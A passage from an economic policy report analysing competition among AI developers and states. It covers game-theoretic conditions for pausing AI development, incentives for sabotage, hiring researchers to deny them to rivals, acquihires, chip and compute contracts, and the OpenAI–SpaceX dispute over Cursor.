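| 20% | 0 | −1.0 | −2.6 | −1.8 |

At 20%, a side that expects its rival to stop should stop too, but a side that expects its rival to build should also build. With these payoffs, stopping is the better choice only if the chance that the rival stops is more than

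(1 − q)W / (qD)

Each side must be at least 44% sure that the other will hold back when q is 20%, but 90% sure when q is 11%. Just above the threshold, restraint is stable in theory but requires each side to be nearly certain of the other's restraint. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and concludes that cooperation should be possible by their own estimates. At exactly 10%, with D nine times W, cooperation would work only if each side were completely sure that the other would hold back.

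Tan reaches a different conclusion about D because in his model somebody always deploys, so a state that waits suffers the catastrophe anyway. In the stag hunt, both sides can avoid the catastrophe by stopping. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a verifiable halt is possible, which can't be determined from the payoffs alone.

The threshold also depends on how much the people in charge want to win. In the comments on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader suggests that W could be as large as D or larger, because winning might let a leader shape the whole future, and getting superintelligence soon could let an individual live almost forever instead of dying of old age. The threshold is 50% if W equals D and 80% if W is four times D. The author replies that most government decision-makers aren't thinking about life extension, but concedes that the heads of AI companies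 might be. The essay's argument is therefore weaker for companies than for states.

The same reader notes that losing may be bearable if the winner shares most of the loser's values. A side that fears losing less can stop even if it has less trust that its rival will stop too. The threshold doesn't change, because a side that builds alone can't lose the race.

Real rivals are also unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about two states, assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing none. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If they fear it less, they face the problem of trust. In another case, the leader pauses but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. When the two are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. A pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller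 advantage. AI companies often have leads of only a few months, so by this reasoning they are in a poor position to pause.

### What carries over to companies

The pre-emption formula applies to companies as well as states, but a company can't do nearly as much damage. Delaney's list of possible attacks runs from hacking to assassinations, missile strikes and high-altitude nuclear explosions. A company might pay for hacking or cable-cutting. It would also usually have several rivals instead of one, so it would gain less from weakening any one of them. With five equal developers and r = 1, making one rival 10% less effective raises the attacker's chance of winning by only 0.4 points. On a $2 trillion prize, that is worth about $8 billion, barely more than the $7 billion cost in the first example. With eight developers, it is worth about $3 billion, which is less than the attack costs.

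Governments can also put a company out of the race, which nobody can easily do to a great power. Suppose an attack would raise a company's chance of winning from 30% to 35% if it isn't caught, but the company has a 30% chance of being caught and losing its licence to operate or its computing power. Its overall chance of winning then falls to 24.5%, so the attack isn't worthwhile however large the prize is. With these numbers, a chance of exclusion above one in seven is enough to deter the attack.

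Exclusion works as a deterrent only if it comes before the prize is won. A court that takes four years to reach a verdict can't exclude a company from a race that ends in two, and a company powerful enough to ignore the verdict has even less to fear. When the prize is decisive, fast investigations and court orders are more useful than large fines.

Investors can both discourage and encourage attacks. Stakes in a rival, such as Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic, discourage attacks on it, and an investor with equal stakes in two rivals gains nothing when one takes business from the other. But shareholders can't lose more than they invested. A company worth $1 trillion that could gain another $1 trillion by winning has a W/(W + D) of 50% if it counts only its shareholders' money. The people who run it may well care about their own lives and everyone else's, which would lower the threshold.

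Root's account of mutual sabotage and Hendrycks and colleagues' account of deterrence are therefore poor predictions of how two American developers would treat each other, but they are more useful for predicting who else might attack a developer. Delaney treats the United States as a single player but notes that private companies make many of its key decisions about AI. If China did sabotage American AI, its targets would mostly be companies' data centres and researchers, so companies could become victims without having attacked anyone.

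### Whether a lead could become permanent

All of this depends on whether a lead can last. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. The leading economy has a decisive economic advantage when these gaps reinforce each other, so that its lead keeps growing and the follower becomes less and less able to compete.

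In a much simpler version, a leader starts 10% ahead. Each year, better research and higher profits add 30% to the lead, while copying by the follower removes 40%, for a net loss of 10%. After ten years, the lead is 3.5%. If research and profits add 50% instead, the lead grows by 10% a year and reaches 26% after ten years. A modest change in either rate can determine whether the follower catches up or falls further behind.

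Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found both patterns. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, is enough to create a lasting advantage. The leader can also gain one by learning from its larger user base or spending its profits on more hardware. A follower can delay or prevent these slower kinds of dominance, but is unlikely to stop an intelligence explosion once it has begun.

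Sytsma concludes that a follower's strategic interventions work best while the gap is small. The same would apply to sabotage, which is worrying because the best time to attack would be before anyone could tell whether the lead was temporary. Some attacks would then target leads that were going to disappear anyway.

Sytsma's model favours a lasting advantage by assuming that AGI can replace human labour perfectly, that it works reliably, and that nobody loses control of it. The share of simulation runs that end in dominance depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it can't be read as the probability of a lasting advantage. The model's results for economies also may not carry over to companies, because a company's rivals can often raise money from the same investors and buy chips from the same supplier.

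There are good reasons to doubt that victory would be complete. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which may sometimes prove unworkable. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author also question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. Delaney adds that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, and that a follower might steal the leader's models. Nuclear weapons protect states, not companies, but a government that has them could also prevent a company from ruling its country.

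In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that, given the uncertainty, the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter hostile military uses of AI. For a company, the nearest equivalent is defence, which is useful whether or not the prize proves decisive.

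AI companies that fall behind have so far caught up quickly, but one could still gain a permanent lead later. A company that expects this to happen soon may already think an attack is worthwhile.

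## Judging the contest for researchers

A developer can legally weaken a rival by hiring its researchers. The hire usually strengthens the employer too, so outsiders find it hard to tell which effect the employer paid for. Whether very high pay is suspicious depends on what the researcher would produce at each company.

### The denial calculation

Suppose that a researcher would produce v for a firm, and that the firm would lose L if a rival hired the researcher instead. The firm is then better off hiring at any price below v + L. If the rival would gain g, the firm wins the bidding when

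v + L > g

If v is $20 million, L is $60 million and g is $70 million, the firm pays just over $70 million for a researcher who produces $20 million. It loses $50 million on the hire, but it would have lost $60 million by letting the rival hire the researcher. The hire is denial because it would not be worth making if the rival were unaffected, and it doesn't protect the firm from copying, theft or attack. The researcher's output covers $20 million of the price, and the other $50 million is spending on disruption.

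The two companies together don't lose when the firm hires the researcher, who produces $20 million there. If the rival had made the hire, it would have gained $70 million and the firm would have lost $60 million, for a joint gain of $10 million. Customers who would have preferred the rival's better product do lose, and they have no say in the bidding.

The result depends heavily on L. If the two companies sell to different customers, L is close to zero and the researcher goes wherever they produce more. If the firm would lose as much as the rival would gain, L equals g, and the firm will outbid the rival for any researcher who is of any use to the firm.

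The formula also applies to retention pay. When an employer raises a researcher's pay to match an outside offer, the raise is best counted as defence as long as the new pay stays below v, because the employer is protecting its own output. If the new pay exceeds v, the employer is paying to keep the researcher from working for the rival.

### When denial is a bad bargain

Hiring a researcher to deny them to a rival works badly if the rival can hire someone nearly as good. Suppose the rival in the example could hire a second researcher, worth $60 million to it, for $5 million. That alternative would leave it $55 million ahead, so it would pay no more than $15 million for its first choice. The firm can win with a bid just above $15 million, which is less than the researcher will produce, so the hire is ordinary production. The hire also achieves little as denial, since the rival hires the second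 researcher and still takes perhaps $51 million of the firm's business.

Having more competitors also weakens the motive. If the rival's $60 million would come equally from four companies, each would lose $15 million. The firm will then bid at most $35 million, and the rival will get the researcher. Each company would rather another one paid to outbid the rival, just as each would rather leave sabotage to another company when the field is larger.

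How easily companies can find substitutes depends on how many researchers there are. The economics paper *Defensive Hiring* estimates that 10% higher pay brought in about 1.7% more researchers between 1970 and 1995, but only 0.7% more between 1996 and 2019. Its title refers to hiring that keeps researchers away from competitors, which this report calls denial rather than defence. When the supply of researchers responds so little to pay, nearly every hire takes someone from another employer, even if the hire has no hostile purpose, so a rival's loss of staff is poor evidence of denial.

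### Meta's recruits

The best-known pay figures come from Meta's recruitment drive in 2025. After its Llama 4 model disappointed, Mark Zuckerberg rebuilt the company's AI organisation around a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe offers to individual researchers of several hundred million dollars, and sometimes more than $1 billion.

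These are accounts of offers. No signed contract is public for them, or for the package of more than $200 million that Meta reportedly gave Ruoming Pang, who had led work on foundation models at Apple. According to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026), Pang joined in July 2025 and left after seven months. My guess is that the package paid out evenly over four years, in which case he would have received about $29 million. Headline figures can be much higher than what a company pays someone who leaves early.

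Even the full sum could be payment for what a researcher produces. Gizmodo reports that in mid-2025 Meta expected to spend $66–72 billion that year, mainly because of data centres and AI hiring. A researcher who makes $70 billion of spending 0.3% more productive adds $210 million in value. Nobody can measure such a contribution in advance, but a company that had just released a weak model had good reason to bet on it.

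Several recruits left quickly. The Decoder (2025) reports that Meta confirmed Ethan Knight had quit its core research team within weeks. It also cites a Financial Times report that Shengjia Zhao, one of the original developers of ChatGPT, had threatened to return to OpenAI and had signed the paperwork. Gizmodo cites a count of at least eight exits from the superintelligence team in its first two months, but some of those people had worked at Meta for years, so the count doesn't measure how many new recruits stayed.

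Meta has repeatedly hired staff from Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. By April 2026 it had reportedly hired at least seven members of the founding team (Tech Times, *Meta Raids $12B AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab*, 2026). OpenAI was hiring from the start-up too, but the company had grown to about 130 people and was still attracting well-known engineers. Although hiring away founders would be an effective way to cripple a small competitor, Meta would have been paying for damage that benefited OpenAI at least as much and that the start-up could partly repair.

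One of Meta's recruits from the start-up was Andrew Tulloch, among the best-paid employees in the industry. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, cites a person briefed on the matter who said Tulloch was leaving, and adds that he had waited until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant in September. The delay suggests that Meta hired him to work on its products, and not only to keep him from other companies.

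Hiring a researcher can keep them from a rival only briefly. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and joined Meta in August. In the example with $60 million at stake, if the damage would have built up evenly over four years, a hire who leaves for the rival after seven months has saved the firm only about $9 million.

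### Who gains staff and who loses them

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the newest figures on staff movement between developers. They come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies.

| Developer | Hires per departure | Period | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
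|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | not reported |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, hired about twelve people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, so its position has since become much worse. The ratio of hires to departures is less reliable for comparing companies than for tracking one company over time. If two firms with 1,000 researchers each lose 100, and one hires 200 while the other hires 2,000, their ratios are 2 and 20 although their staff are equally loyal. Anthropic's ratio of 22 partly reflects how fast it was growing.

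Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The rest went elsewhere, and some started companies. In August Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to found Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. These new laboratories make it harder for a company to keep a famous researcher from competing with it. The company has to outbid investors as well as other developers, and each new laboratory then starts recruiting.

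Researchers change employers partly for money, but they also want computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people had left for reasons including large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a stock market listing.

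DeepMind may have hurt its position in the contest for researchers by protecting its knowledge. In 2025 it introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo for some papers so that competitors would benefit less from its research. Zeki's researchers think this may have put off people who wanted to publish, a drawback of guarding against copying that would not appear in a security budget.

Anthropic has kept people without matching every offer. A 2025 report by the investment firm SignalFire found that Anthropic had retained 80% of the staff it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). Amodei said he would not match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, OODA Loop reports. The rising value of their shares may have encouraged staff to stay, in which case Anthropic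 could find it harder to keep them once they are free to sell.

### Hiring a whole team

An acquihire gives the buyer a working team at once. In the newer form, the buyer hires a start-up's leading staff and usually pays the start-up for a licence, but does not buy the start-up. Competition on the Merits' *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?* notes that such a deal looks more like an employment contract than an acquisition.

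Microsoft hired much of the staff of the chatbot developer Inflection this way in March 2024. In August 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a licence from Character.AI and the return of its co-founder Noam Shazeer, a former Google researcher. In July 2025, it reportedly paid $2.4 billion for a licence and key staff from the coding start-up Windsurf. The largest of these deals was Meta's $14.3 billion deal with the data company Scale AI in June 2025. Kan and colleagues interpret it as a way to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and the best members of one of its research teams. Meta also received a stake in Scale, so the $14.3 billion was not all for hiring.

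Both of the best-known hires took leading roles. Wang runs Meta's AI effort, and Shazeer became one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models. Shazeer then left for OpenAI in June 2026, so if Google hired him mainly to keep him from its rivals, that worked for less than two years.

*Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) shows how a large firm can use an acquihire to keep staff from a rival, even when the start-up competes with neither firm. In the model, two large firms each privately know whether they are a good match for the start-up's staff, and the first can make an offer before the second. If the first firm is a bad match, buying the start-up would lower their combined profits, but it may buy anyway because the second firm could be a good match and become a stronger competitor by acquiring the start-up.

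Suppose a bad match would cost the first firm $20 million, and it would lose $100 million if the second firm made a good one. If the start-up accepts any offer that covers its own expected profits, the first firm buys the start-up whenever it thinks the second firm has more than a 20% chance of being a good match. If the first firm had bought a technology instead, it could later license it to the firm that can use it best. It can't do this with people, who stay in the wrong job until they resign.

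A ban on acquihires would not always help customers in this model. It helps them most when good matches are neither rare nor common. If good matches are rare, firms don't bother to hoard talent, so the few deals that happen are good ones, and if they are common, most deals are good anyway.

The model fits young, little-known start-ups better than famous AI laboratories. Benkert and colleagues find that hoarding is most likely when a dominant firm faces a challenger, and less likely when firms bid at the same time, when the start-up can bargain hard, and when there are many competitors. Every large developer knew about Shazeer and Wang, so Google and Meta had little chance of reaching them before anyone else noticed.

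Some AI acquihires raise a more direct concern because the start-up competes with the buyer. ProMarket argues that a frontier start-up's team is effectively the competitor, since the rest of the company can't keep competing without it. L in the denial calculation then includes all the business the start-up would have won from the buyer.

Britain's competition authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger and cleared it in September 2024. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) intends to check whether companies use acquihires to avoid merger review, and a group of Democratic senators has urged it and the Department of Justice to treat such deals as mergers. *Hiring is Not a Merger*, by the technology lobby group CCIA, argues that these are routine business agreements. A review would help in judging motives mainly because officials could demand the forecasts a buyer made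 before the deal.

### Do incumbents pay researchers to sit idle?

The most serious accusation about keeping researchers from rivals is that large companies hire them and give them nothing to do. Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian make the academic case in *Talent Hoarding and Upstream Innovation*, a 2026 working paper. In their model, top researchers are so scarce that a challenger can't replace one whom the dominant firm keeps "on the bench". The dominant firm protects its existing profits, and society loses whatever the researcher would have discovered elsewhere. Wu and Qian recommend limits on garden leave, narrower non-compete agreements for researchers with public funding, and pressure on companies to use the researchers they employ.

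One study examined the effects of a US Supreme Court ruling that weakened patent protection for some software firms. Those firms then retained more of their skilled employees, as one would expect if they had begun trying harder to keep staff because their inventions had become harder to protect.

*Gotta Catch ’Em All?*, a post on the competition law blog Truth on the Market, objects that the data show only this rise in retention. The idle researchers, excluded rivals and lost discoveries all come from the model's assumptions, nearly all of which rule out the possibility that the firms were simply managing their staff well.

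The objection is right that the test cannot distinguish denial from defence. When patents protect an invention less, a departing employee can do more damage by taking know-how to a competitor, so a firm has more reason to keep its employees even if it keeps them busy. This would be defence, and it predicts the same rise in retention as denial does. To tell the two apart, Wu and Qian would need to show that the retained employees produced less.

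*Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone* (2023) does measure output. It compares American inventors who joined large established firms with those who joined young ones. Pay rose by 12.6% more for those who joined the large firms, while their innovative output fell by 6 to 11%. Promotion to management did not explain the difference. This is better evidence that firms hire people to keep them from rivals, since the large firms paid more for inventors who then invented less. But slow decisions in large companies could have the same effect, and the inventors were not idle, since they still produced around 90% as much. The study also covers inventors in general, in years before the present contest over AI.

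### Garden leave and non-competes

Stories about AI researchers who are paid to do nothing mostly concern people who have already resigned. During garden leave, an employer keeps paying a departing employee but does not let them work or join a competitor. Techrights (2025) quotes a report that DeepMind put some staff on garden leave under non-compete agreements, which bar an employee from working for a rival for a set time. In Britain, these clauses last between six months and a year, according to the website The State of AI. The site also quotes a former employee's complaint that a year is "forever in AI". Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, publicly urged people not to sign non-compete agreements.

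Garden leave can't be production, since the employee produces nothing. Suppose keeping a researcher at home for a year costs $1 million and saves the employer $3 million of business. The leave is defence if the saving comes from secrets that go out of date during the year, and denial if the researcher knows no secrets and would have done good work for the competitor. An employer that cared only about secrets would release people whose work it had already published, so a record of whom DeepMind released early would help show whether its garden leave is defence or denial.

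California courts don't enforce non-competes, so developers there rely on pay, shares and confidentiality agreements, or sue over secrets that staff take to new employers. Where garden leave is legal, it delays departures more than it prevents them. DeepMind still lost staff to Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Its share of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted in its home region of Europe, Africa and the Middle East also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% three years later, Nolan reports. Non-compete clauses may even have contributed to that fall, if they discouraged people from joining.

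### What the hiring record supports

Most of the evidence suggests that developers compete for researchers for the work they will produce. The developers that gain the most researchers are also growing fastest, and the most expensive recruits whose work is publicly known led teams or helped build products. Retention pay is defensive, as is garden leave when it protects secrets. Both are clearly common, though no developer publishes what it spends on them. The evidence that developers also try to deny researchers to rivals consists of theoretical models, a modest fall in output among inventors at large firms, and any use of garden leave that isn't meant to protect secrets. No public record shows an AI developer hiring someone mainly to keep them from a rival.

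That does not prove that denial is rare, because a company is unlikely to advertise it. Denial could also explain part of what a company pays for a researcher who works hard. In the first example, the researcher produces work worth $20 million, and an observer who saw only that work would miss the other $50 million.

The best way to tell whether a company hired researchers for their work or to keep them from rivals would be to compare the recruits' output with that of similar researchers who turned down the same offers. Published papers are a poor measure of output, because companies embargo them and people who move into industry publish less anyway. Internal records of computing power, code and experiments would be better. If recruits got little computing power and few tasks while their employer fought to keep them, that would be strong evidence of denying them to rivals. For recruits who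 did get real work, the deciding evidence would be whether the estimate behind the offer justified the pay by what the person would build or by where else they might have gone.

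## Judging the contest for chips, data centres and access to models

Higher prices lead to more chips after a delay, whereas higher pay brings in few new AI researchers. A developer that wants to keep chips from a rival by buying them up therefore has to keep buying as factories expand. It may be easier to make the rival's chips more expensive or, if the rival is also a customer, to stop serving it.

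### When pushing up a price pays

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from making an input more expensive even if it uses the input itself. Higher costs force rivals to raise their prices or sell less, so the firm can charge more too. It gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its own cost per unit does. Unlike selling below cost, the tactic can be profitable without driving anyone out of business.

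The simplest way to raise a rival's costs is to buy more of an input than one needs, but this rarely pays. Suppose two developers each buy 100,000 accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, at $30,000 apiece. If one of them places extra orders and pushes the price up by 10%, each pays $300 million more for the chips it needs. The developer that placed the extra orders has also bought chips it doesn't need.

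Suppose the pusher buys 10,000 surplus chips at $33,000 each and later resells them at $27,000 each, losing $60 million. Suppose also that it gains 50 cents for every dollar it adds to the rival's costs. The table shows the results in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Pusher's extra cost for chips it needs | Loss on surplus chips | Rival's extra cost | Pusher's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
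| Both pay the market price | 300 | 60 | 300 | −210 |
| Pusher has fixed prices for 80% of its chips | 60 | 60 | 300 | +30 |
| The same, but the surplus chips sit idle for good | 60 | 330 | 300 | −240 |
| Both have fixed prices for 80% of their chips | 60 | 60 | 60 | −90 |
| No fixed prices, but the rival needs 250,000 chips | 300 | 60 | 750 | +15 |

A company that drives up the price of a chip to hurt a rival gains only if a contract shields it from the increase or the rival depends more on the chip, and even then the profit is small. The higher price hits every rival that buys the chip, so fewer other companies benefit than after an attack on one company. But moving the price of a chip that the whole industry buys would take far more than 10,000 units.

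Google is probably the best placed to try it, because it designs its own chips and higher prices for Nvidia chips would hurt it less than most of its competitors. There is no public evidence that it has tried.

### Buying to use and buying to block

Competition lawyers call it foreclosure when a company keeps rivals away from an input or from customers. A big order isn't enough to show foreclosure, since a company that expects to grow also places big orders. Three signs are more useful, though each has an innocent explanation.

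The first is idle capacity. Chips in a warehouse earn nothing, so the buyer may have some other reason for having them, but they may also be idle because a building or power connection is late or the buyer planned badly. IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*, citing The New York Times, reports that xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis used less than half its computing capacity in 2025. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that engineers ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when they tried to connect the site to SpaceX's other data centres. SpaceX then rented it to Anthropic, which it would have been unlikely to do if the chips had been bought to keep them from rivals.

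An exclusivity clause, which stops a supplier from serving anyone else, is stronger evidence. It can still be reasonable if the buyer paid for a factory and doesn't want competitors to use it for free. A promise to pay for a minimum quantity binds the buyer but leaves the supplier free to sell to others. If such promises shut anyone out, they shut out other suppliers, because the customer has already spent its budget.

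The third sign is a ban on resale. A developer that has bought too much would normally sublet the surplus, so it has little reason to accept a ban without a lower price in return, and even less to ask for one. Suppliers have their own reasons to want a ban, such as complying with export controls or stopping cheap resold chips from undercutting their sales.

### The largest supply contracts

Anthropic's contracts are the easiest to examine because the company had to describe them before selling shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the amounts and the conditions for leaving the contracts.

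| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (Google-designed chips) | about $161.2bn in rent | five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | at least $114.5bn | July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't repair it |
| Google and others, later deliveries | $125–150bn (estimate) | delivered 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
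| Amazon | at least $110bn | April 2036 | As with Google |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | May 2033 | As with Google, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | up to $44.6bn | 2033 | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | about $41.3bn | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda can't secure its site |
| AMD | expected to exceed $20bn | first capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD commits a serious breach and doesn't repair it |

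These sums mix minimums, maximums and estimates, so their total means little. Tom's Hardware puts it at $782–807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier confidential document, that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion over ten years and must pay about 80% of it whether or not it uses the capacity. That fixed part matters most for judging denial, because it shows how much Anthropic would lose by holding computers it didn't need.

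Anthropic says it is buying because customers want more than it can supply, and its accounts support this. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went on serving customers, and most of the rest on training, research and internal use. It also pays extra for short-term capacity when it runs out, which it would have no reason to do if it had spare chips. The terms in the table include no exclusivity clause or resale ban, but a prospectus doesn't include every contract term.

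Anthropic's contracts could turn out to be a terrible bet without being an attempt to keep capacity from rivals. A rival could object that they look far ahead of any need. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest with a stated amount would cost about $103 billion a year on average, more than twice Anthropic's yearly revenue at its second-quarter rate. But Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and its revenue in the first half was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier. If growth slows, paying to leave the surplus idle rather than subletting it would suggest that Anthropic meant to keep it from rivals.

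OpenAI has also spread its orders across suppliers. In October 2025 it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and the next month it announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Its agreements on memory chips look more like an attempt to corner a market. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, with a target of 900,000 wafers a month (a wafer is the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts chips). Press estimates put that at up to 40% of world output. OpenAI's stated purpose was to equip its Stargate data centres, but a hostile reading is that it wanted to reserve memory so that competitors, who all need it, would run short, because production takes years to expand.

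A letter of intent is weaker than an order, so the announcement alone can't settle the question, but delivery records could. The hostile reading would be much more plausible if OpenAI took memory without having the accelerators to go with it, or asked the two manufacturers not to supply others.

Electricity is harder to hoard, because the largest users are adding to the supply. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation for data centres' own use, enough to power 65% of American homes. A company that builds its own power station leaves existing ones to others, though it still competes for turbines and gas. But a place in the queue for a grid connection delays everyone further back. A developer that held a connection for years with no chips on order could be suspected of trying to keep it from rivals.

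Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centres need, and says it will work to cover electricity price increases caused by its demand where it can't add new generation. Its rivals might suspect that it wants regulators to require the same of every developer, which smaller ones would find harder to afford. According to the second IBTimes UK article, Anthropic hasn't yet worked out what to do about capacity it leases from existing data centres. Lobbying for a compulsory rule that exempted leased capacity would support the suspicion.

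### Renting computers from a rival

Anthropic rents computing capacity from four companies that also make models: Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. The first three are also its investors. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. OpenAI buys capacity from Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, and from Amazon, a large shareholder in Anthropic. Google also rents from SpaceX, paying about $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for around 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment, according to Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire*.

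SpaceX is the most interesting supplier because it competes with its customers and, unlike Amazon and Google, has no known stake in Anthropic to protect. Once all the capacity is delivered, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is 36% of the yearly cost that Tom's Hardware estimates for the five largest contracts. From early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could quickly take away a large part of Anthropic's capacity.

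Whether SpaceX would want to cancel Anthropic's lease depends on how fast it could find another tenant. Suppose the cancellation cost Anthropic $20 billion of profit, and a tenth of this went to SpaceX's Grok while the rest went to OpenAI, Google and others. SpaceX would gain $2 billion. If the computers stood empty for four months, it would lose $12.4 billion in rent, and even one empty month would cost it more than the $2 billion it gained.

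The restraint could fail if SpaceX could replace Anthropic on the day it left, because cancelling would then cost SpaceX nothing. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says that rents for very large groups of connected chips are rising, which suggests that such computers wouldn't sit unused for long. However, few companies could rent so many chips, and the most likely ones also compete with Grok.

For now SpaceX seems to need the money more than it needs to hurt Anthropic. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that these rentals bring in more than half of SpaceX's income. According to a New York Times report cited by IBTimes UK, Musk temporarily renamed an internal chat group "Sell compute because we can't compete" in August and insisted that revenue per chip mattered more than test scores. SpaceX may also want a hold over a competitor. A cancellation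 or a sharp rise in rent soon after Grok caught up would support this suspicion.

A landlord could also harm a tenant while still collecting rent, for instance by delivering late or repairing slowly. Late delivery is common, so a single delay is weak evidence of deliberate harm. The evidence would be stronger if one landlord's delays fell mainly on tenants that compete with it.

The suppliers that own shares in Anthropic probably have little control over it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of its stock that carries almost no voting rights.

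### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

Programmers use Cursor to write code with models from several developers. In April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership to train its own models on Colossus, saying that a lack of computing power was holding those models back, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that the agreement let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion. SpaceX chose to buy in June and completed the purchase on 14 August, paying in its own shares.

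Cursor needed computing power and SpaceX had spare capacity, so the deal could put that capacity to productive use. But it also gave SpaceX control of a product through which customers find and use its competitors' models.

Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed 12 November as the final date, 76 days away and the longest notice OpenAI's contract allowed. Until then, OpenAI would not provide new models, including Astra, its most capable. The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, so it couldn't wait to see how SpaceX behaved.

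OpenAI gave a defensive reason for the cut-off, saying it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and pointed to Musk's admission under oath that xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs. It also said that Astra gave it a greater responsibility to know how customers used its models.

The competing explanation is that OpenAI wanted to weaken a rival coding tool and hurt Musk, who had been suing it through the spring. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic, and Musk wrote that he couldn't care less.

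The plan was a rather weak attack. Even if half the traffic on OpenAI's models had left Cursor, Cursor would have lost only 2.5% of its total traffic, though perhaps a larger share of its revenue if those users paid more than average. Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. That made the plan an incomplete defence too, because OpenAI's outputs would still have appeared in an editor that SpaceX owned.

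OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access as planned. On 12 November it extended the access without setting a new end date. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that technical progress by both teams made this possible and that the agreement strengthens the protections on its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

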